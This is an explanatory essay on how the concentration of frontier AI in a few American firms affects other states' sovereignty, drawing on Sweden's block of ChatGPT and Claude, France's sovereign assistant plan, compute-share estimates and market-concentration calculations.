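# The Concentration of AI in a Few American Firms and the Sovereignty of Other States

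## What is concentrated, and what sovereignty means here

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the leading ones come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral in Paris, is far smaller. People and governments all over the world use the American models, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look things up, summarise documents and prepare decisions. Some of those governments worry that they are giving up some control over their own affairs.

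A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

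### A request from a ministry in Stockholm

On 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, which include the prime minister's staff and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers and began redirecting staff who try to open them to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. According to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), employees had been using AI services without any agreement between the government and the companies on the security of what they typed. Copilot had gone through a risk assessment and received extra safeguards. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) specifies that the ban covers the browser versions, and some employees can still use both models through an internal platform, Intric. The Government Offices had already blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, according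 to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Telecompaper's *Abu Dhabi government rolls out Copilot to 35,000 civil servants* describes a much larger rollout by another government that chose Microsoft.

When a civil servant in Stockholm asks Copilot to summarise a submission on fishing quotas, the request passes through four layers: the application, the model, the data centre and the chips.

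Microsoft runs the application. It receives the text, adds its own instructions and decides which models the product uses. If the question needs current information, Copilot Chat can also send a query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has separate data terms, under which Microsoft acts as an independent controller of the data. EU data protection law and the ministry's contract apply to all of this. But Microsoft is an American company, so American law also binds it.

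Copilot's default models come from OpenAI, and Microsoft runs them on Azure, its own cloud. Since 24 July 2026, OpenAI can also handle Copilot requests on infrastructure it operates itself, unless the customer's administrator switches this off (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Copilot also offers Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft at first left Claude off by default for European customers because it fell outside the company's commitment to process their data within Europe. In some Office applications, Claude is now on by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026. Requests to Claude go to Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

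So a Swedish official whose computer blocks Claude could still be using it indirectly, depending on the settings. The block changed the contract under which the model is used. This does improve information security, but every company in the chain so far is still American.

Microsoft then sends Copilot's calls to the closest data centres in the region, though they can also go to other regions. If the data centre is in Sweden, Swedish law governs the building and EU law governs the data in it, but the company that operates it is still subject to the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018. According to the French outlet ActuIA, the act allows American authorities to demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data are stored abroad.

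The chips at the bottom are most likely Nvidia's, since it supplies most of the market. Nvidia designs them in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives the Dutch and the Taiwanese some leverage over the supply. But *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) points out that ASML is barred from selling its machines to China as a result of American pressure, and concludes that the United States has de facto sovereignty over parts of the chain it does not own. The most important law at this layer is export control, which requires companies to get a government licence before supplying a technology to foreigners. These controls can change quickly. Foreign parliaments had no vote when the Biden administration issued a new framework for AI chips in January 2025, or when its successor revoked it in May, a reversal recounted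 in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Refusing, reading, shaping

The summary of the fishing submission thus depends on several companies and on the one government with authority over them. They could deny the ministry service, read its data, or shape the answer it gets.

A company or government can refuse access at every layer, but the effects arrive at very different speeds. If Microsoft closes the account or a developer withdraws its model, the tool stops working the same day, as happened when Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026. If the US government refuses an export licence for chips, the chips already in the data centre keep running and the shortage builds up over years.

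Accounts differ on how wide the second channel is. A Microsoft representative told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that a demand for content under the CLOUD Act requires a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious and specific crime, and that the company systematically contests requests for its customers' data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry had asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. PPC Land reports that he could not, and Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access* quotes his reply as "No, I can't guarantee that."

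Requests may be rare and a judge may check each one, but the French or Swedish government still has no veto. Microsoft also has a stake in the question, and its account covers only the CLOUD Act. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, recall PRISM, the surveillance programme that linked American technology firms with intelligence agencies. Moving the servers does not solve the problem either. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localisation, where the data are stored in the country, from data sovereignty, where the country also controls the technology that stores and processes them. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden provides only localisation.

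No one needs a warrant or a licence to shape the answer, and it can happen unintentionally. The developer's choice of training data, the application's added instructions and the ranking of search results all affect which of the submission's forty pages end up in the summary. Governments outside Europe have acted on this concern. Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias" (quoted in Tanner and colleagues), and Taiwan built a model as a counterweight to Chinese ones.

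The three channels roughly match an older scheme in political theory. Srivastava and Bullock use Steven Lukes's idea that power has three faces: compelling someone to act, setting the agenda from a strong position, and forming what others want. Refusal is a clear case of the first, and shaping answers is a clear case of the third. Reading data fits the second less neatly, though a government that knows its counterpart's drafts does negotiate from a stronger position. The scheme is useful mainly as a warning that compulsion is easy to observe, while influence on preferences is hard to measure at all. A cut-off gets reported in the news, but a slanted summary looks like any other and takes an experiment to detect.

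When a ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, two of the three channels at the model layer close, because the developer can't take the model back and doesn't see the requests. The third stays open because whoever trained the model has already shaped its answers. The ministry also still had to buy the chips from someone.

### Authority, capacity and dependence

None of this affects Sweden's sovereignty in the legal sense. Srivastava and Bullock call this sense "sovereignty as an institution", the shared understanding among states that only states hold final political authority. Big technology companies are richer than most countries, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. If sovereignty meant only this, no AI company would threaten it.

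Sovereignty in the other sense is practical, meaning what a state can actually do. A government may have the legal right to run its tax office but lack the means. A review described to the Assemblée nationale looked at sovereignty in this sense, asking how far the French state controls the hardware, software and data it uses for its own work. Sovereignty is best understood here as both a state's authority to govern itself and its practical capacity to use that authority. Dependence is reliance on a supplier that would be expensive and slow to replace. It puts a state's capacity at risk without changing its authority.

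Dale uses a stricter definition, under which a sovereign country develops AI on its own infrastructure, with its own data and talent, and without depending on foreign platforms or corporations. He finds that arguably only China qualifies. Because even the United States fails this test, it does little to distinguish Sweden's position from Abu Dhabi's. Tanner and colleagues prefer a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, and they judge full self-sufficiency infeasible for almost everyone. Their institutions, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from several of the American companies concerned, a possible conflict of interest when they recommend interdependence. However, the supply chain Dale describes, which relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, supports them on this point.

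Importing something does not by itself make a country less sovereign. An import starts to matter for self-government when it has few substitutes, when the buyer cannot stockpile it, and when the seller stays involved after the sale. Imported coffee meets none of these conditions. A Swedish ministry can switch exporters and keep several weeks' supply, and the exporter learns nothing about the ministry's work. A hosted frontier model fully meets the last two conditions, because the ministry buys inference one request at a time and each request passes through the supplier's systems. Whether it meets the first depends on how good the alternatives are, which changes from month to month.

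Singh and Sengupta put the trade-off into a small formula. Let O measure a country's openness to foreign AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The benefits are g·ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and the cost of exposure is pO, which grows in a straight line. If α is the weight that the government gives to sovereignty and λ its sensitivity to risk, openness is best where the last bit of it brings as much as it costs:

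(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp, and so O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer end is best. When a supplier's government becomes less predictable, p rises and the sensible amount of openness falls, though it need not reach zero. The hard part is estimating p, which the formula does not supply.

Sovereign AI is the policy of bringing some of the layers under a state's own ownership or law. France offers the clearest contrast with Sweden. *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a single assistant for about a million state employees as part of a €655 million pledge for AI. The state's digital directorate leads the project and Mistral helps to build it, according to *法国将为公职人员配备“主权可控”的AI工具* (罗, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The stated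 aim is to avoid reliance on foreign tools. French law would then govern a French official's request at the application and model layers, but the request would very probably still run on American chips.

On this account, the United States and China are producer states, which host frontier developers. All others are dependent states, which must obtain frontier models from those two. France is a borderline dependent state because it has a serious developer of its own, though not one at the frontier.

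### When the state is a union

Sweden and France, both EU members, have answered the same question in opposite ways, and the union's structure allows this. A single state can buy software, protect its secrets and police its markets under one government, but the EU divides these powers between the union and its members. The treaties leave national security to the members, while the European Commission largely handles competition law across the single market. National bodies do their own buying, but above certain values they must follow formal procedures under European rules. The French Sénat gives thresholds from €143,000 to €5,538,000, depending on the buyer and the type of contract.

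The EU's central institutions also buy cloud services. The Assemblée nationale heard that in 2026 France's Health Data Hub chose the French cloud company Scaleway after a tender, while the Commission turned to European providers, including Scaleway, for its own agencies. These two decisions were made separately and happened to agree, but the Swedish one differed. An American supplier thus faces a single powerful competition authority but 27 security policies and many purchasing departments, and it can reach agreements with them one at a time.

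The split also makes losses of sovereignty harder to attribute. Political scientists speak of a "sovereignty cost" when a state accepts another authority, as EU members do when they let Brussels make rules on AI. Srivastava and Bullock add that membership can be a "sovereignty boon" where the union gives its members capacities they would lack alone. For example, the EU can at least try to impose terms on Google, which Sweden could hardly do by itself. When a Swedish minister cannot decide something about AI, the reason may therefore be the EU's authority, in which case the limit is not evidence about American firms.

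### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In 2024, the French government's AI commission said that "our lag in the field of artificial intelligence undermines our sovereignty" (quoted in Srivastava and Bullock). More generally, the claim is that a few American firms' lead in AI reduces other states' ability to govern themselves. A weaker claim is that the market for frontier AI is concentrated. People often infer the stronger claim from the weaker one, but this inference needs an argument because either claim can be true without the other.

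Tanner and colleagues treat concentration in a few firms and concentration in a few countries as separate concerns. If ten American developers of equal size competed fiercely, economists would not call the market concentrated, but a ministry abroad could lose access to all ten at once because they would be subject to the same export-control office. Sweden's choice among ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot was a choice among three vendors under one jurisdiction. If instead a single American developer dominated the market, but a free open-weight model a few months behind it was good enough for ministry work, the market would be very concentrated and the ministry could still switch to the open-weight model.

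The stronger claim also needs a baseline. Sweden is plainly more exposed than it would be if it had equally good models of its own. But a ministry that reads submissions faster with Copilot may also govern better than one with no AI, and Srivastava and Bullock expect states to seek sovereignty through AI as well as over it. The claim holds only if a supplier's use of its power to refuse, read or shape, or the fear of that use, prevents a government from making or carrying out a decision that it otherwise could have. That loss must also outweigh the capacity that the same service provides.

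## Who owns the chips, data centres and leading models

Researchers have tested the weaker claim, that the supply of frontier AI is concentrated, by counting chips, data centres, cloud services and models. The American share is high at nearly every layer. How high depends a good deal on what they count, and some figures that look independent are the same figure.

### Where the 75% comes from

The most commonly quoted figures are that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives both shares and says the United States "controls" its 75%. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins by stating that 90% of the compute for frontier AI is in those two countries.

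MUFG and CNAS both use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. MUFG credits the Federal Reserve as well, but the Federal Reserve's chart (2026) also uses Epoch's data. CNAS cites a 2025 page by Epoch AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* how they built the dataset. They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public sources, and recorded about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. A system qualified if it used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. In March 2025, the American systems in the dataset together equalled about 850,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for AI compute. The Chinese systems equalled 110,000 and those in the EU 50,000.

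Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and adding a single large system can shift the shares noticeably. The Chinese data are the weakest. China's share seemed to climb to about 40% in early 2022 and then fall, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this happened. Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese data as a lower bound. Outsiders can't easily recheck the data, because the public version described in Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* rounds the Chinese entries and omits their names. Pilz and colleagues argue that the country shares are robust because they compared them with other data. Still, it would be unwise to insist on this evidence alone that the US share is 75% rather than 65%.

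Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, provides a second estimate, based on customs records and domestic chip production. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The first estimate relied on company announcements, which are prone to different errors from customs records, so the agreement between the two on the American share is stronger evidence than repetition of the first figure.

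They agree less on China, and smuggling might explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. If the customs estimate missed all these chips, China's true share would be about 15% after all.

The second estimate is also much more recent. The compute in newly sold chips grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock has grown at that pace, the compute installed by March 2025 is only about a fifth of the total in late 2026.

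But both estimates count chips by location, not by owner. A chip that Microsoft installs near Stockholm counts as Swedish, and one that a foreign company installs in Texas counts as American. Neither estimate is therefore enough to support MUFG's word "controls".

### Who designs the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of AI compute. All except Huawei are American. MUFG puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%.

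These figures are estimates because chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell. Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, prices, analysts' reports and press coverage. The highest plausible figure for a chip designer is typically about twice the lowest. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

Errors of this size hardly affect the comparison with China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if the true figure for 2026 were twice as high, a country that lost access to American chips could not get nearly enough from Huawei.

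Nvidia's serious competition comes from other American firms. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the start of 2026 came to a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia could therefore lose a lot of its market share without the American share changing much.

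### Who owns and runs the data centres

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is on Google's own chips. The 71% covers what the five companies own anywhere in the world, while the 72% from the customs data covers what is located in the United States, whoever owns it, so the similarity of the two figures is a coincidence.

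OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of owners because they rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. The ownership estimates involve some guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, but Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

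Figures for cloud services, through which most customers rent compute, are much less reliable. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) says that a handful of firms hold 70–80% of the global cloud market, but it cites no data, and the figure covers every kind of cloud service. Pilz and colleagues quote an older figure from the research firm Gartner, which gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 68% in 2019.

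American dominance looks smaller when measured by the number of sites rather than their computing performance. The insurer Allianz Trade counts 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Marty and Warin cite a survey of 132 major AI clusters in which the EU narrowly leads, with 27 clusters to 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But the American sites are far bigger, so performance is the better measure when considering frontier models.

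For governments outside the United States, though, the more pressing question is who runs the data centres on their own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It reviews 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth a combined $360 billion, in 123 countries other than the United States. During 2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or sovereign clouds. They then read the underlying sources and checked each entry by hand.

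They coded a company as a project's operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They gave well-known cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and France's OVH this label by default, then reviewed each case and removed the label if the company had only supplied money or hardware. An operator's nationality is that of its headquarters. If a Swedish pension fund owned a building outside Stockholm and Microsoft ran the cloud inside it, the project would count as American.

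| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, inside or outside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the total value. The main problem is the bottom row, which covers projects whose operators are unknown. The American share of the value would be 48% if none of these operators were American and 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Richardson and colleagues also write that foreign companies operate projects worth about 53% of the total, but they count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Counting those companies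 as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15%.

The sample may also be skewed because the search was for sovereign projects, and nobody advertises an ordinary Amazon data centre in Frankfurt as sovereign. The American share of all projects outside the United States may well be higher than in the sample, so the figure could be an underestimate. Using investment as a stand-in for computing power adds another error of unknown size, since land and labour cost more in some countries than others.

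### From ownership to legal reach

The operator's nationality matters because of the principle behind laws like the CLOUD Act: a state may claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over whatever is on its territory. Richardson and colleagues use this to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could reach through one route or the other. They take a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add the American-operated part of the rest:

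0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

For AI data centres, using 56% instead of 48% gives a result of 80%. This calculation combines two different measures, because Synergy counted the capacity of very large data centres, while the 48% is a share of investment that includes projects not yet built. The result is therefore best read as "most".

A legal claim doesn't guarantee control. If the host government disagrees, the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the two states. Using a domestic operator removes the American legal claim based on the operator's nationality, but it leaves American export controls in place, because every AI project in the review that gave information about its chips used American-designed ones.

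### Where developers train the leading models

Pilz and colleagues report that American companies took part in developing 338 of the 476 notable AI models that Epoch AI had recorded by early 2025, and trained 18 of the 25 largest. A chart in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to August 2026, adds up the compute used to train each year's models, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart includes only models with an estimate of their training compute, and it gives the largest models the most weight. That weighting is reasonable for a question about the frontier, but it hides a lot of smaller work elsewhere.

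In a study published by CIRANO, a research centre in Quebec, Marty and Warin find that very few firms can train a leading model from scratch: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, Meta and possibly Anthropic in the United States, and Baidu and Huawei in China. Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can adapt it cheaply, sometimes on a single chip, but they start from what the first developer made. Only 24 countries have data centres capable of training a full-scale model, and more than 160 have no significant AI compute.

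The study is a synthesis, however, and takes those country counts from work by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. Its list of firms is out of date. It includes Anthropic only tentatively, omits Moonshot and Alibaba, and describes DeepSeek as "fictitious but plausible", although DeepSeek is a real company whose assistant the Swedish government has blocked.

Marty and Warin also make a reasoning error. Their strict test of "compute sovereignty" requires a country to host its data centres, own them and obtain its chips free of foreign control. They suggest that France might pass, but it fails the third condition because, as they note, its chips come from Nvidia and a Taiwanese factory. The distinction between setting weights and adapting them still holds despite these errors, but other sources give better figures for the shares.

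### How far behind the open-weight models are

If a government loses access to American models, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and lag some months behind the leading American ones, which matters a lot to a government that has to rely on them.

The gap sounds smaller in a much-quoted figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put Anthropic's leading model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition in March 2026 (*Stanford Dropped AI's Report Card. America Is Losing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE concluded that *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026). But the figure compares two countries, doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and is now most of a year old.

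A small percentage gap can amount to a lag of months. If the best score on some test rises by 1% a month, a model that is 2.7% behind is nearly three months behind. The lag in time is more useful to a ministry, because it shows roughly how far back the ministry would fall if it had to switch to the weaker model.

A government would also need somewhere to run the substitute model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2.8 terabytes, filling the memory of 35 H100 chips and leaving none for handling requests. A government could easily afford a few dozen chips, but serving a million civil servants would take many more, most likely from Nvidia.

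### What governments are building on

Many governments have responded with projects of their own, and CNAS keeps the most systematic index of them. It held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it was released on 20 April 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), written by one of the index's compilers. By the August 2026 update, it held 184 projects in 67 countries.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects with documented government support, an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset, and a real investment in infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is public, the government must have contributed at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Projects that provide computing power must have their hardware in the country or its region, but model and data projects need not. The index excludes the United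 States and China, as well as purchases of ready-made AI services, so Sweden's use of Copilot would not qualify.

CNAS finds that even with these rules, more than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the real figure is probably higher because some entries do not specify their chips.

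A project can be called sovereign and still depend on American firms, as the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud does. A government department sponsors the $3.54 billion project, and its stated aims include keeping sensitive data in the emirate. It runs on Oracle's cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS counts it as sovereign, but under Richardson and colleagues' rules its operator would be American.

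Of the roughly 63 projects, 25 disclose their base model, meaning the existing model they started from, and 14 of these used Meta's Llama. About three fifths of the disclosed foreign base models are American, according to CNAS. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries. The strongest open-weight models available are Chinese, so most governments that adapt an open-weight model have not chosen the strongest.

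The index counts projects, so a small language model for one region counts as much as a multibillion-dollar data centre. Some projects have only been announced. "Partner" is also a broad term, covering anyone from the chipmaker to the supplier of the base model. These figures are good evidence that American technology is nearly everywhere in sovereign AI, but weak evidence of how much any one government relies on it. The trend is slightly away from dependence, as the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April release and the August update.

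### Concentration by firm and by country

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A single supplier gives 10,000, and a hundred equal ones give 100. Squaring gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones.

Take four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

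Now suppose the first three firms are American and the fourth is Chinese. By country the shares are 90% and 10%, and the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. The customer has the equivalent of 3.3 firms to choose from, but only 1.2 countries.

One index can also change without the other. If a court split the largest firm into two equal American firms, the index by firm would fall from 3,000 to 2,200. The index by country would stay at 8,200, because both firms would still be American and subject to the same export-control office.

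The supply of real compute is also clearly far more concentrated by country than by owner. With 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, the index by country is between 5,300 and 5,600, depending on how the rest is divided. That is equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. If Google owns 25% and the other four big American owners share 46%, the index by owner is between 1,150 and 1,800, equivalent to about six to nine equal owners. The comparison is rough because the first index is based on where the compute is located and the second on who owns it.

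Neither index measures how quickly a customer could replace a supplier, which may matter more for sovereignty than the supplier's share. Meta has a large share of the base models used in national projects, but it has little power to refuse service because those governments already have the weights on their own machines. If a tax office had spent two years building its procedures around a hosted model, that model could be much harder to give up, even with only a tenth of the market.

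## Theories of why AI supply concentrates and how that gives power over states

Markets tend to end up with few suppliers when production has a large fixed cost and each extra customer is cheap to serve. Frontier AI fits this description because a developer trains a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, the training cost per customer is $10 with 100 million customers and $1,000 with one million. The developer with fewer customers has to charge more, lose money or offer a worse model.

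### What pushes towards few suppliers

The fixed cost is also growing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which cites research from 2024, the cost of leading-edge AI grows 2 to 3.5 times a year, which would multiply it by 8 to 43 over three years. Even the US government spends far less than the companies do. It put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

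Chips are useful for more than the final training run, because researchers also need them to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which L is research labour (human or AI) and C is the compute available for experiments:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling the compute alone does so by 37%. The exponents behind these figures are rough, but it is hard to dispute that a country that hires brilliant researchers and gives them few chips won't get full value from them. Big developers may also get more out of the same idea than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help large models a lot but barely help small ones. In an example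 with made-up numbers, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient.

AI now does some of the research, which could widen the lead. Anthropic develops its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR, an evaluation organisation, unusual access. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic probably increased its research compute at the same time. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

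Having many users may be another advantage. Phenomenal World's *Breaking Up Google* (2024) argues that Google's search engine is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can do the job better than several, because the engine improves with every search. If a dozen engines split the same searches, each would learn less. AI assistants can also learn from their users, for example from the answers people reject. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are still close, even though ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so this advantage can't be decisive for model quality.

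Distribution may matter more. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others billions to make its search engine the default, because a default keeps customers even when a rival is just as good. Swedish civil servants who try to open ChatGPT and are sent to Copilot are similarly steered to a default.

Cloud companies also finance the developers that rent from them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023, according to Phenomenal World, which describes such investments as a way to gain control with only partial ownership. A newcomer without such a backer has to find both money and chips elsewhere. This control is limited, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from more than one cloud company.

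These causes would produce a few large firms in any country, so they don't explain why the firms are American. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) points to US military funding of research. In 1960 the Department of Defense provided 80% of federal research money, and by the mid-1960s the government paid for two thirds of the research at electrical equipment companies, which then included IBM and AT&T. Segal adds that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, although China trains close to half of the top tier. These advantages took decades to build, so a dependent state can't acquire them with one large budget.

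### What pushes the other way

The fixed cost of a good model may be lower than most people thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data on its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also credits algorithms with a large part of the recent gains (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

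A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two months on 50,000 H100 chips, the EU's total for March 2025 in Pilz and colleagues' incomplete dataset. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and this estimate assumes the run achieves 40% of that. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $200 million, well within France's pledge of €655 million.

This doesn't mean that France could have built Claude. The $200 million excludes failed runs, experiments, data and salaries, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. France would also need Anthropic's algorithms, which are secret.

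Still, the paper changes the explanation of the American lead. If the final training run is fairly cheap, more of the lead must come from knowing how to do it well and from having the compute to learn how. Know-how is harder to buy than chips, but it also leaks through publications and employees who change jobs.

How quickly a follower can catch up depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall, compared with an older estimate of about threefold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the high result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers used an enormous amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms,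 so later models would look very efficient by comparison regardless of progress at the frontier. That seems to me a fair criticism of the 60-fold estimate, though a follower does benefit when the model it has to match is inefficient.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms. The follower reaches the leader's present level once the compute required has fallen tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln r years if algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r each year. That is 25 months if r is 3, 15 months if r is 6 and 7 months if r is 60. The lag grows if the leader keeps its methods secret, or if those methods work poorly on small models, as Davidson describes. So algorithmic progress makes last year's capability affordable to many countries, while the frontier can stay concentrated.

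Developers that are behind can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers instead of repeating the research. This only works while they have access to the stronger model, so a state that relied on distillation would also lose its source of improvement if it were cut off.

More efficient models are cheaper to run too, and competition leads developers to pass some of the savings on to customers. But lower prices make it harder for a newcomer to earn back its training costs. They could also hurt the current leaders, because most commercial frontier developers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, carry more debt relative to income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry. If some of them failed or merged, supply would become more concentrated.

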